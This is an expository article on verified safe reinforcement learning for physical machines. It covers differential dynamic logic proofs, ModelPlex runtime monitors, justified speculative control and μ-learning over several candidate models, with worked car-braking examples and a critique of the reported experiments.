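# Verified safe reinforcement learning with several candidate environment models

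## Safety proofs and runtime monitors for learning machines

Verified safe reinforcement learning methods let a physical machine, such as a car, train, drone or robot, learn by trial how to act, while a computer-checked mathematical proof limits the actions it may try. Reinforcement learning finds the actions that earn the most reward, but alone it gives no assurance about what happens during the trials. Formal verification provides that assurance, but only about a model, which is a mathematical description of the machine, its control software and its surroundings.

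Often nobody knows in advance which model is right, because a road may be dry or icy and the brakes may be new or worn. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) start from a set of candidate models, one of which might be accurate. Each model has its own controller and safety proof. The learning agent has to act safely from the start, before it has any evidence about which candidate fits.

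A safety proof is of little use if its model doesn't match the real system. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) gives the deliberately silly example of someone who proves a model of a bouncing ball safe, then renames the file from bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't make any car safer. Real mismatches are subtler but have the same consequence.

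### The learning loop

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, such as a car's position and speed, and picks an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent then adjusts its policy, its rule for choosing actions, and repeats the process. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) states the usual goal, which is to find the policy that maximizes the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where R₀, R₁, … are the successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the most common setting, the agent does not initially know how its actions change the state or what rewards they will bring.

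An agent that drives a car, with a reward for arriving early and a penalty for collisions, learns about collisions by colliding. Testing the finished policy does not solve this problem. In *Safe AI for CPS* (cyber-physical systems, or computers that control physical motion), Fulton and Platzer argued in 2018 that self-driving cars have become too complex for testing to establish their safety. They also argued against relying on probabilities, unless a probabilistic answer is good enough for the purpose. A disturbance with a 5% chance can be ignored in one short trial, but it may well occur over a long drive. Their safety analysis therefore covers every possible outcome, however unlikely, which requires a language that can describe software and motion together.

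### Hybrid programs and the safety formula

A hybrid system mixes discrete decisions by software with continuous physical motion. A hybrid program is a short program that describes one. It has only a few kinds of statement:

| Statement | Read aloud |
| --- | --- |
| `x := e` | set x to the value of e |
| `x := *` | set x to any real number whatever |
| `?Q` | go on only if Q is true; otherwise discard this run |
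| `x′ = f(x) & Q` | let x change along this differential equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
| `α ∪ β` | do either α or β |
| `α; β` | do α, then β |
| `α*` | repeat α any number of times, possibly none |

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is the logic in which people state and prove claims about hybrid programs. It adds two operators to ordinary logic and real arithmetic. The formula [α]P is true when P holds after every possible run of the program α, and ⟨α⟩P is true when P holds after at least one run. Nearly all the safety claims in this field have one shape:

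`init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe`

The formula means that if the system starts in a state where init is true, then safe is true after every possible run in which one decision by the controller (ctrl), followed by a stretch of physical motion (plant), is repeated any number of times. The motion may stop after any length of time, so "every possible run" covers each moment along the way, and a collision halfway between two decisions would make the formula false.

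KeYmaera X is the theorem prover for this logic. A proof in it breaks a claim about a large program into claims about its parts until only real arithmetic remains. According to Platzer, the code that must be correct for the proofs to be correct is under 2,000 lines long, and separate proofs in two other theorem provers, Isabelle/HOL and Coq, confirm that the logic is sound. KeYmaera X normally calls an outside solver (Mathematica or Z3) for the final arithmetic, so users normally have to trust that solver too. No algorithm can settle every formula in the logic, and people usually have to guide the harder proofs by hand.

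### A car approaching an obstacle

Take a car at position p, moving at speed v along a straight line towards a fixed obstacle at position o. Its software makes a decision at least once every T seconds, and it can either accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B. As a hybrid program with a safety claim:

```
init   ≡  A > 0,  B > 0,  T > 0,  v ≥ 0,  o − p > v²/2B
ctrl   ≡  (?(o − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B); a := A)  ∪  (a := −B)
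plant  ≡  t := 0; {p′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 and t ≤ T}
safe   ≡  p < o
```

This is the car example from *Safe AI for CPS* without the random disturbance. Feng and colleagues use the same arithmetic for a train that must stop before the end of the track it has permission to enter. The variable t is a clock that restarts at zero after each decision, and the condition t ≤ T ensures that the software runs again within time T. In *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, a tutorial for the older version of the prover, Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015) point out that such a clock sets only an upper limit, so the proof also covers software that reacts sooner.

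Both distances in the program come from basic mechanics. A car braking at rate B from speed v takes v/B seconds to stop and averages v/2 over that time, so its stopping distance is v²/(2B). At 10 m/s (36 km/h) with B = 5 m/s², that is 10 metres.

Accelerating takes more room, because the car is committed for up to a full cycle. During that cycle it covers vT + AT²/2. At the end of it the speed has risen to v + AT, and stopping from there takes a further (v + AT)²/2B. Before it may accelerate, then, the car needs a gap of more than

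`vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B`

With T = 1 s and A = 2 m/s², the three terms are 10, 1 and 14.4 metres, for a total of 25.4 metres. A car with 20 metres of clear road ahead is in no danger, but it must not speed up.

The controller in this program is deliberately nondeterministic, meaning that it allows a set of actions and leaves the choice among them open. It never states when the car *should* accelerate, and with a kilometre of open road it permits both full acceleration and full braking. One proof therefore covers every controller that stays inside the set, whether it is cautious, sporty or still being adjusted by a learning algorithm. Nondeterminism also keeps the proof feasible. Platzer (2019), in *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, mentions the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X, whose decision table divides the possible situations into half a trillion regions.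 These were too many to verify one by one, so its verifiers worked from a simpler symbolic description. Choosing *well* among the safe actions is an optimisation problem, which reinforcement learning can address. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) divides the work this way, using proof to establish which actions are safe and reinforcement learning to choose among them.

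Platzer describes how a modeller can find the test in front of a := A by attempting a proof. The modeller may begin with an unconditional choice between accelerating and braking. The proof then gets stuck on the accelerating branch, and the missing condition is the one under which accelerating is safe.

### What the invariant does

The loop in the safety formula can run any number of times, so checking every round individually is impossible. The proof therefore uses induction, which requires an invariant. An invariant is a condition that holds at the start, implies safety, and still holds after each control cycle if it held before.

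The loop invariant is o − p > v²/2B, which means that the car still has room to stop. The safety condition p < o is too weak to be the invariant, because a car one metre short of the obstacle at 10 m/s satisfies it and will crash whatever the software does. The stronger condition is part of init, so it holds at the start, and it implies p < o because v²/2B is never negative. It also holds after each control cycle. If the car brakes, the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change. The test allows the car to accelerate only if there is enough room for a full cycle of acceleration and the stop after it.

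For example, suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a gap of 25.5 metres, just above the limit. It accelerates for one second, covering 11 metres and reaching 12 m/s. The gap is now 14.5 metres and the stopping distance is 14.4 metres. Accelerating again would require a gap of 32.6 metres, so braking is the only action left, and the car stops 10 centimetres short of the obstacle.

Now let the real brakes deliver 4 m/s² where the model has 5. From 12 m/s the car needs 18 metres to stop and has 14.5. It hits the obstacle at a little over 5 m/s. Every step of the proof is still valid; B was wrong. (An engineer who is unsure of B can write one model for each plausible value and permit only actions that are safe under all of them, which is where model update learning begins.)

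### ModelPlex: from a proof to a runtime test

As Mitsch and Platzer (2016) point out in *ModelPlex*, a proof about a model applies to the real system only if the system fits the model. No one can prove in advance that a physical car fits a model, since that would take a perfect description of the car. But one can check, while the car is running, whether the model allows its behaviour so far. ModelPlex, a procedure built into KeYmaera X, turns a proved model into such a check.

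Mitsch and Platzer's check tests pairs of states. Given the measured values before and after a step, it tests whether some run of the model leads from the first to the second. Testing the safety condition would be useless, because by the time p < o fails the car has already hit something. Testing the invariant would also be too late, because once the stopping distance exceeds the gap, the proof no longer guarantees that any action will help. An invariant also describes only what stays true when the model runs, so testing it doesn't show whether the real car behaves like the model.

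This question has a direct translation into dL. Write p, v, a and t for the old values and p⁺, v⁺, a⁺ and t⁺ for the new ones. The question is then whether this formula is true:

`⟨(ctrl; plant)*⟩ (p = p⁺ and v = v⁺ and a = a⁺ and t = t⁺)`

A car cannot check the formula directly while driving, because it contains a loop, open choices and a differential equation. ModelPlex simplifies it with the proof rules of the logic. It first replaces the loop with a single round, which is permissible because the repeated program can do anything one round can. The choice between accelerating and braking becomes an "or", and the test becomes a condition on the old values. ModelPlex then replaces the differential equation with its solution, which fixes position and speed after some duration of at most T, and the clock reading t⁺ gives that duration. Only arithmetic remains. ModelPlex's output is the formulas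 that the prover cannot close, which would mean failure in an ordinary proof. They are the conditions that nobody can establish beforehand but that the car can check against sensor readings as it drives.

ModelPlex produces two main kinds of test. A controller monitor checks whether an action is one that the model's proof covers, and it does so before the command reaches the engine or the brakes. For the car it comes to this:

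```
v ≥ 0,  p⁺ = p,  v⁺ = v,  o⁺ = o,  and either
    a⁺ = A   with  o − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B
or  a⁺ = −B
```

The equations in the first line are there because a decision by the software changes the acceleration and nothing else. At 10 m/s with a 30-metre gap both actions pass. At 20 metres only braking does. (The monitor that Fulton and Platzer print for their version of the car repeats the stopping-distance condition in the braking case, a condition that already holds if the car has complied with the model up to then.)

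A model monitor checks whether an observed transition, from one sensor reading to the next, is one that the model allows. It therefore tests the physics along with the decision:

```
0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T,  v ≥ 0,  v⁺ ≥ 0,  o⁺ = o,  and either
    a⁺ = A   with  o − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B,
             v⁺ = v + At⁺,   p⁺ = p + vt⁺ + A(t⁺)²/2
or  a⁺ = −B  with
             v⁺ = v − Bt⁺,   p⁺ = p + vt⁺ − B(t⁺)²/2
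```

If the car brakes for one second from 10 m/s, the model allows only one result, a speed of 5 m/s after 7.5 metres. If the brakes slowed the car at only 4 m/s², it would be moving at 6 m/s after 8 metres, and those readings satisfy neither branch.

People can write such conditions by hand, but they easily make mistakes. Mitsch and Platzer give an example from their water tank model, whose program contains t := 0. Putting t⁺ = 0 into the model monitor would be wrong, because the clock keeps running after the reset. Deriving the conditions by proof rules prevents such errors and also completes the slow computation ahead of time. Deciding whether a formula of real arithmetic is true for *all* values can take doubly exponential time, but evaluating one for the values just measured takes time proportional to its length, which is fast enough for an on-board computer.

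Exact equations like v⁺ = v − Bt⁺ would fail on almost any real sensor reading, so the model needs to include the expected error before it is proved safe. In *Safe AI for CPS*, the acceleration is off by an unknown disturbance of at most d_max. The proof therefore assumes a braking strength of B − d_max, which increases the stopping distance to v²/(2(B − d_max)). The resulting monitors tolerate deviations up to d_max, but the car has to keep larger gaps.

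### What a "true" verdict guarantees

Each monitor has its own proof. If a model monitor returns true, then some run of the model leads from the old state to the new one. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a state that satisfies init, and every transition so far has passed the model monitor, then the current state is safe and satisfies the invariant. For the controller monitor, they prove that if the invariant holds now and the monitor accepts an action, then the action is one of the controller's proved choices and preserves the invariant. These guarantees apply only when a monitor returns true. A result of false is harder to interpret, because monitors can also raise false alarms.

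The controller monitor acts in advance, but the model monitor checks a transition that has already happened, so a large enough deviation from the model may already have caused damage. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which checks before each action whether the next state would still satisfy the invariant if the physics deviated from the model by up to a fixed amount. Someone has to supply that amount, and they concede that no guarantee is possible if reality may be arbitrarily far from the model.

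In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) measures how often real software stays within a proved model. Autoware is an open-source driving system widely used in research and also used in some deployed vehicles. Ishii took the part that steers a vehicle along a planned path, proved a simplified model of it in KeYmaera X, and wrote the monitoring conditions by hand, following the ModelPlex method. He then ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Tokyo's Shinjuku district in two simulators. The recordings contained more than 2,600 stretches of driving in the simpler simulator and about 2,000 in the more detailed one, each leading up to a target point. With a tolerance of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, the vehicle met all the conditions and reached the target in 83.9% of stretches in the simpler simulator and 77.3% in the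 more detailed one.

Whenever the vehicle met all the conditions in a stretch, it reached the target, at every tolerance. This is a little stronger than what Ishii had proved, which is that *some* sequence of control choices reaches the target. The proof doesn't apply to roughly one stretch in six (more than one in five in the detailed simulator), where the driving fell outside the conditions, mostly because the starting state already did or because the vehicle broke a condition and then missed the target. The conditions cover the vehicle's state and the controller's commands but don't compare the measured motion with the differential equation, so they are closer to a controller monitor than to a model monitor. Ishii evaluated them afterwards on recordings, so no monitor intervened during the driving.

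### Monitors as shields

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces a learning agent's unsafe actions. A controller monitor checks each action the agent proposes, and accepted actions go through to the machine. When the monitor rejects an action, the shield needs a fallback known to be safe in the current state. Feng and colleagues show that a fallback is certain to exist if the controller is proved to have at least one permitted action in every state satisfying the invariant. A program can then compute such an action, which in the car example is full braking.

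The shield does not depend on how the agent learns. The agent can be a table of numbers or a large neural network, because the safety proof does not involve its inner workings. This matters because learning software is very hard to verify directly, though people do attempt it. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), for example, applies dL to a car controlled by a neural network and requires the car's position to stay positive. Platzer adds that a monitor can speed up learning. An agent that crashes without one has to work out which of its last few dozen actions caused the crash. A monitor immediately identifies accelerating at 20 metres as the mistake, and the agent avoids the crash if its brakes are as strong as the model assumes.

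## Justified speculative control: learning under one verified model

A monitor keeps a car safe only while the real brakes match the model, so a learning algorithm also needs a rule for when they don't. Fulton and Platzer proposed one in 2018 with justified speculative control (JSC), which uses a single verified model. While the observed motion fits the model, the agent may take only actions that the safety proof covers. When the motion doesn't fit, the agent may take any action, which is the speculation in the name. Their 2019 multi-model algorithm builds on JSC.

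### The loop

JSC wraps around an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. It needs only two functions from that algorithm, one that picks an action from a given set and one that learns from the result.

```
repeat until the run ends:
    if the last transition passes the model monitor:
        allowed := the actions that pass the controller monitor
    else:
        allowed := all actions
    pick an action from allowed, and take it
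    observe the new state and the reward, and learn from them
```

The car from earlier is 20 metres from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s, with modelled braking of 5 m/s² and acceleration of 2 m/s². Only braking passes the controller monitor. After one second of braking, the model predicts a speed of 5 m/s and a gap of 12.5 metres. If the sensor readings match, the model monitor returns true and the controller monitor checks the available actions again. Accelerating for one second and then braking to a stop would now take 10.9 metres, so both actions pass and the agent can choose whichever has the higher estimated reward.

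If the real brakes provide only 4 m/s², the sensors measure a speed of 6 m/s and a gap of 12 metres, so the model monitor returns false. The agent can again choose either action, but only because JSC has stopped checking them.

JSC checks only the latest transition. It never discards its model, and it restores the restriction as soon as a transition fits the model again.

The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) uses the term "action masking" for methods that let the agent choose only from safe actions, and "action replacement" for methods in which a shield replaces unsafe actions the agent proposes. Justified speculative control (JSC) is action masking as long as its model fits.

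### The safety theorem and its proof

Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model is accurate and the system starts in a state where init is true, then every state the agent reaches is safe. The guarantee holds throughout training, and also for the finished policy if someone supplies a known-safe fallback.

A model is "accurate" here if, for every state and every action the controller permits in it, the model's differential equations allow the motion that actually follows. An accurate model may also allow motions that never happen, for example by including a whole range of disturbances, and it may be wrong about actions the controller forbids.

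The proof reuses the invariant from the original safety proof. Call it J. The original proof has already established three facts about it:

```
init → J
J → safe
J → [ctrl; plant] J
```

The start state satisfies init, so J holds there. Suppose J holds in some later state and the last transition passed the model monitor. JSC then offers only actions that pass the controller monitor, so ctrl permits the chosen action. Because the model is accurate, plant allows the motion that follows. The step is therefore a run of ctrl; plant, and by the third fact J still holds afterwards. The new transition also fits the model, so the restriction stays in force and the same argument applies to the next step. J therefore holds in every state the agent reaches, and because J implies safe, all of those states are safe.

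The argument depends on a model monitor that returns true for *every* transition the model allows, and ModelPlex doesn't always produce one. Some of its simplification steps make the monitor stricter than the model, which causes false alarms. In the scheme of Mitsch and Platzer, a failed check triggers a fail-safe action, so a false alarm delays the machine. In JSC, a false alarm allows every action, including those the proof rules out, even though nothing is wrong with the model.

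The accuracy condition is demanding because it covers states the agent has not yet visited. Krasowski and colleagues find the same requirement throughout provably safe reinforcement learning. They note that the model has to cover everything in the real system that matters for safety, and that without such a model these methods don't apply. An engineer can widen a model until it is certain to cover the real system, but Feng and colleagues point out that a conservative model may make the agent overly cautious.

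### Should a mismatch lift the restriction?

Fulton and Platzer argue for lifting the restriction to accepted actions once the model has failed. The controller monitor rejects an action because the proof doesn't cover it. After the model fails, the proof no longer covers the accepted actions either, so nothing justifies confining the agent to them. Slides for their talk show a permitted action that should carry the agent clear of an obstacle but in reality takes it straight into one. Similarly, if a car's brakes have failed completely and its controller permits only braking, the car will crash, when a swerve that the proof doesn't cover might save it.

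 The argument establishes that the restriction no longer carries a guarantee, which falls well short of showing that the agent is safer without it.

The car with weak brakes illustrates the gap in the argument. It is 12 metres from the obstacle at 6 m/s. If it keeps braking at its real 4 m/s², it stops within 4.5 metres. Even with the wrong braking value, the controller monitor would have allowed only braking, because it would calculate that accelerating for one second and then stopping takes 13.4 metres. But JSC has just switched that monitor off. If the agent accelerates for one second, the car is 5 metres from the obstacle at 8 m/s and needs 8 metres to stop. Even if it then brakes, it hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s.

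JSC removes the protection when the agent's situation is least understood, even though a slightly wrong model may still be a useful guide. The agent is also poorly prepared to choose for itself. JSC kept it from trying the forbidden actions while the model fitted, so any experience it has of them comes from earlier mismatches.

Fulton and Platzer don't claim a guarantee here. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer call this part of JSC a best-effort attempt.

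### The cruise-control experiments

Fulton and Platzer tested JSC in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which a follower car adjusts its speed to a leader on a straight road. The state consists of the gap between the cars and the rate at which it changes. The follower can drop back at a fixed relative acceleration, close in at another, or hold the relative speed. The verified model always permits dropping back, so a follower that only dropped back would satisfy the safety proof. The model permits closing in only if enough room will remain after one control cycle to reverse the approach, and it permits holding the relative speed only when that speed is zero.

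Fulton and Platzer used Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the future reward for each action in each state. They rounded distances and speeds to a grid to keep the table finite. They trained one agent with JSC and one with plain Q-learning, then ran each learned policy from every start state on the grid except those where even maximum braking would end in a crash. They classified each run as a crash, as falling behind if the follower lost the leader, or as steady if neither happened.

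In the first experiment, the simulator behaved exactly as the model predicts. In the second, it had a 5% chance of shifting the cars two units closer together, which the model doesn't allow for. Each entry is a number of start states.

| Simulator | Training steps | JSC: crash | JSC: falls behind | JSC: steady | Q-learning: crash | Q-learning: falls behind | Q-learning: steady |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
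| Fits the model | 1,000 | 0 | 12,559 | 289 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| Fits the model | 10,000 | 0 | 12,538 | 310 | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| Fits the model | 100,000 | 0 | 12,375 | 473 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| 5% position errors | 1,000 | 3 | 12,539 | 306 | 10,950 | 1,745 | 153 |
| 5% position errors | 10,000 | 7 | 12,502 | 339 | 10,546 | 2,215 | 87 |
| 5% position errors | 100,000 | 5 | 12,359 | 484 | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

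Each agent's counts add up to 12,848 in every row, but the paper's text gives 20,000 possible start states. The larger number may include the hopeless starts that the evaluation left out.

With an accurate model, JSC had no crashes, as expected from the theorem, and Fulton and Platzer also saw none during training. After 1,000 steps, JSC had more steady runs than plain Q-learning (289 against 42), but also more runs that fell behind (12,559 against 2,162). These counts support only part of Fulton and Platzer's conclusion that JSC learns more efficiently, with more steady runs and fewer that fall behind. The JSC follower avoids hitting the leader mostly by falling behind, which it does from about 98% of start states. Plain Q-learning is also a weak baseline here, since it still crashes from 82% of start states after 100,000 steps, barely better than after 1,000.

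In the second experiment JSC crashes from 3 to 7 start states, and Fulton and Platzer attribute all of these crashes to the injected errors. Such an error can make a later crash unavoidable. Suppose a car is 11 metres from an obstacle at 10 m/s, with brakes that stop it in 10 metres, and a jolt moves it 2 metres forward. It then brakes exactly as the model predicts, so every further transition passes the model monitor, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s. The controller monitor can preserve the invariant but can't re-establish it, so a return to the modelled physics doesn't by itself restore the guarantee.

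These numbers don't show whether lifting the restriction was a good idea. Fulton and Platzer compared JSC with plain Q-learning, which has no restriction. They didn't test an agent that keeps the restriction after a mismatch, or one that simply drops back. Since the errors were rare, JSC's low crash count could come entirely from the steps on which the restriction was active.

### A reward for returning to modelled states

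Fulton and Platzer also tried a variant, called JSCQ, that changes the speculating agent's objective after a mismatch. The agent then earns reward for getting back to where the model fits. This requires turning the model monitor's yes-or-no answer into a distance, so that a smaller error earns a higher reward. For the car with weak brakes, for instance, the first prediction is off by 1 m/s and half a metre.

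They compared the two versions at three levels of perturbation, apparently the chance of a position error:

| Perturbation | Crashing start states, JSC | Crashing start states, JSCQ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

The differences at 5% and 25% are too small to mean much, given that JSC's count at 5% varied between 3 and 7 with the length of training. The gap at 50% is more suggestive, but its size is uncertain because the slides for the talk give 24 where the paper has 34. Fulton and Platzer report no repeated runs or error margins, and they call their experiments preliminary. The experiments all use two cars on a line, three actions and a lookup table.

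The reward also works better for some errors than others. After a single jolt the model is accurate again, so the system can return to modelled behaviour. Brakes that are always weak are harder to handle, because braking always produces a prediction error, while accelerating goes just as the model predicts. If only the equations of motion are considered, a reward for small errors then favours accelerating. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar assessment, saying that the method seems to work well when errors are small and intermittent but is "not a particularly principled approach". It prefers that the system find the cause of its wrong predictions and build a corrected model. Qian and Mitsch later adapted the idea of a numerical monitor to design reward functions that measure how robustly an action stays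 within the verified limits.

### From known positions to camera images

JSC assumes that the positions and speeds of all relevant objects are known, but a camera supplies only pixels. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) extends the single-model approach to images. Its method trains an object detector to find safety-relevant objects before reinforcement learning starts. The agent learns from the whole image, while the controller monitor uses only the detected positions. The system uses action replacement, substituting a randomly chosen safe action when the monitor rejects one.

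The experiments used four simple simulated tasks, including cruise control and steering around obstacles to a goal. A standard learning algorithm, PPO, took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions per task during training (medians over at least four runs). The monitored version took no unsafe actions, and it earned more reward in cruise control (967 against 529) and about the same in the other three tasks.

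Hunt and colleagues' safety theorem requires an accurate model, as JSC's does, and a detector that places every object within a known distance of its true position. The detector requirement is hard to check outside a simulator, although they call their assumptions mild. They trained the detector on synthetic pictures made by pasting a single image of each object onto a single background.

They also left out JSC's model monitor, so their agent never speculates. If its model of the motion is wrong, the agent keeps choosing among actions that are proven safe only under that model.

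## Model update learning: acting safely for every model not yet ruled out

Model update learning, or μ-learning, starts with several candidate models and lets the agent take only actions that are safe under all of them. An engineer who doubts that the brakes deliver 5 m/s² can therefore include candidates with other values. When an observed transition contradicts a candidate, the algorithm permanently removes it, and the agent's actions no longer have to be safe under that model.

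Fulton and Platzer first described μ-learning in *Safe AI for CPS* in 2018, as an outer loop around justified speculative control (JSC). They had in mind a self-driving car that must recognise which situation it is in, such as following a lane or crossing an intersection, and then drive safely in it. In the slides for their talk, they give the safety rule as "Monitor Conjunction of all plausible models", meaning that an action must pass the controller monitor of every plausible model. In 2019 they added a formal definition, a safety theorem and methods for building the candidate models.

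### The algorithm line by line

Each candidate is a *monitored model*, which consists of a proved formula of the form init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe and the controller monitor and model monitor that ModelPlex derives from it. The algorithm also needs a set A of actions and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which supplies the functions choose and update. M is the set of candidates not yet ruled out, and at first it contains all of them.

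```
1   current := start state;  action := none
2   repeat until the run ends:
3       if action is not none:
4           M := the models in M whose model monitor accepts
                 (previous, action, current)
5       allowed := the actions in A that, in the current state, pass
                   the controller monitor of every model in M
6       action := choose(allowed)
7       previous := current
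8       current, reward := environment(previous, action)
9       update(previous, action, current, reward)
```

Lines 3 and 4 filter the surviving set. In the first round there is no transition to check, so every candidate stays. In later rounds the algorithm runs each survivor's model monitor on the latest transition and drops the models whose monitors reject it. A model monitor tests both the action and the motion, but the action has already passed every survivor's controller monitor. So a rejection means the motion didn't fit the model's equations, unless the monitor raised a false alarm.

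Line 5 is the safety rule, which permits an action only if every remaining model allows it. If nine models allow an action and a tenth forbids it, the agent cannot take it, however implausible the tenth model may seem. The candidates have no probabilities attached, and the rule does not go by majority. Because the filtering comes first, a model contradicted by the latest observation no longer restricts the next action.

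In line 6, the learner picks one of the actions that are left. It may take the one with the highest estimated reward, explore at random, or prefer actions that help tell the candidate models apart. The remaining lines carry out the action and pass the result to the learner.

All the theorem proving happens beforehand. With three candidate models and two actions, a control cycle requires at most three model-monitor checks and six controller-monitor checks, each a short arithmetic calculation.

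μ-learning never readmits a model it has dropped, whereas JSC returns to its model as soon as a transition fits again. If μ-learning drops every model, line 5 has no monitors left to apply, so it allows every action.

### Three candidate braking rates

The earlier car accelerates at 2 m/s², with at most one second between decisions. The engineer now has three candidates for the braking rate B: 10, 5 and 2.5 m/s², which might represent a dry road, a wet road and packed snow.

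The program needs one change, which is to replace the controller's braking assignment, a := −B, with the command that the software really gives, "apply the brakes fully". Each candidate's equations then determine how quickly the car slows. With a := −B, braking would be a different action in each model, and a command to slow down at exactly 5 m/s² would fail the controller monitors of the other two candidates. Feng and colleagues also separate commanded from actual acceleration in one of their train models.

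The car is travelling at 10 m/s, 30 metres from the obstacle. It may accelerate only if the gap is more than 18.2 metres for B = 10, 25.4 metres for B = 5, or 39.8 metres for B = 2.5. The gap is large enough for the first two candidates but not for B = 2.5, so the car can only brake.

After one second of full braking from 10 m/s, the car is moving at 0 m/s if B = 10, 5 m/s if B = 5, and 7.5 m/s if B = 2.5. It has travelled 5, 7.5 and 8.75 metres respectively. Suppose the sensors measure 5 m/s and 7.5 metres. The model monitors for B = 10 and B = 2.5 then return false, leaving only B = 5. The gap the car needs before it can accelerate when travelling at 10 m/s falls from 39.8 to 25.4 metres.

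The car doesn't benefit immediately. At 5 m/s with 22.5 metres ahead, all three candidates would have let it accelerate anyway. The difference appears one second later:

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Surviving B | Gap needed to accelerate (m) | Gap needed if all three had survived (m) | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 10, 5, 2.5 | 39.8 | 39.8 | brake |
| 1 | 5 | 22.5 | 5 | 10.9 | 15.8 | accelerate |
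| 2 | 7 | 16.5 | 5 | 16.1 | 24.2 | accelerate |
| 3 | 9 | 8.5 | 5 | 22.1 | 34.2 | brake |

At two seconds the car is allowed to accelerate only because the algorithm has ruled out B = 2.5. At three seconds it has to brake, and it stops 40 centimetres short of the obstacle.

Guessing the braking rate would be dangerous. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 21 metres from an obstacle. The model with B = 10 permits it to accelerate. If B is really 2.5 and the car accelerates, one second later it is 10 metres from the obstacle at 12 m/s, and it hits it at 9.7 m/s even with full braking. If it had braked at once, it would have stopped a metre short.

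### The formal definition

Fulton and Platzer define a μ-learning process as three sequences: actions U₀, U₁, …, states S₀, S₁, …, and surviving sets Mon₀, Mon₁, …. Mon₀ is the full set of candidates, which must be finite. The environment is a function E that gives the next state from an action and the current state, so Sᵢ₊₁ = E(Uᵢ, Sᵢ). Write cm for a model's controller monitor and mm for its model monitor. The sequences must satisfy three conditions at every step i:

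```
availability:  some action u satisfies cm(Sᵢ, u) for every model in Monᵢ
safe actions:  cm(Sᵢ, Uᵢ) is true for every model in Monᵢ
retention:     if m is in Monᵢ and mm(Sᵢ, Uᵢ, Sᵢ₊₁) is true for m,
               then m is in Monᵢ₊₁
```

(The published version has Uᵢ₊₁ in the safe-actions condition. That looks like a slip, because Uᵢ is the action the agent takes in Sᵢ.)

The definition requires the algorithm to keep any model that fits the latest transition, but does not require it to drop a model that the transition contradicts. An algorithm that never dropped a model would also satisfy all three conditions and be just as safe. Dropping models improves performance, but safety depends on never dropping the accurate one.

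By Theorem 1, if a μ-learning process has an accurate model among its candidates, then every state Sᵢ after the start is safe. "Accurate" means the same as for JSC. Fulton and Platzer state the theorem with time-aware models in mind, which include a clock like t in the car program.

### Why the accurate model protects the agent without being identified

The proof is by induction over the control steps. Let m\* be the accurate model and J\* the invariant from its safety proof. The claim is that at every step, m\* is still in the surviving set and J\* holds.

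At the start, m\* is in the set by assumption. If the start state satisfies m\*'s initial condition, then J\* holds there too.

Suppose the claim is true at step i. Since m\* is in Monᵢ, the chosen action has passed m\*'s controller monitor. The argument for JSC therefore applies to m\*. The step is a run of m\*'s `ctrl; plant`, so J\* holds at step i + 1 and the new state is safe. The transition also fits m\*, so m\*'s model monitor returns true and retention keeps m\* in the set. The claim is therefore true at step i + 1.

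The agent doesn't need to know which candidate is m\*, because it takes only actions that pass the test of every model not yet ruled out, and m\*'s test is always among them. In the car example, an agent whose brakes deliver 2.5 m/s² keeps a 39.8-metre gap from the first second, before it has any evidence that its brakes are weak.

The preprint of Fulton and Platzer's paper uses a slightly different induction, which carries forward only that the state is safe and that m\* has not been ruled out. Taken literally, this is too weak, just as the safety condition alone was too weak to be the car's invariant. Either carrying the invariant forward or applying the original safety proof to the whole run instead of a single step fixes the problem. Both fixes need a start state that satisfies m\*'s initial condition. Fulton and Platzer's definition of the multi-model process omits this requirement,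 although their definition for a single model includes it.

As in JSC, the argument also assumes that the model monitor raises no false alarms. In μ-learning, a single false alarm can permanently remove the accurate model, after which the guarantee no longer holds.

### Every survivor's invariant holds at the next state

A similar induction works for each surviving model, whether or not it is accurate. Suppose that model m's invariant holds now and that m survives the next observation. The action passed m's controller monitor, so m's controller permits it. The transition passed m's model monitor, so m's program can reach the new state from the old one. The invariant therefore still holds, by m's safety proof.

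In the car example, this means the car always has room to stop under every braking rate still in the set, so full braking remains safe whichever of those rates is the true one. At the start the car has 30 metres and needs 5, 10 or 20 metres to stop, depending on the rate.

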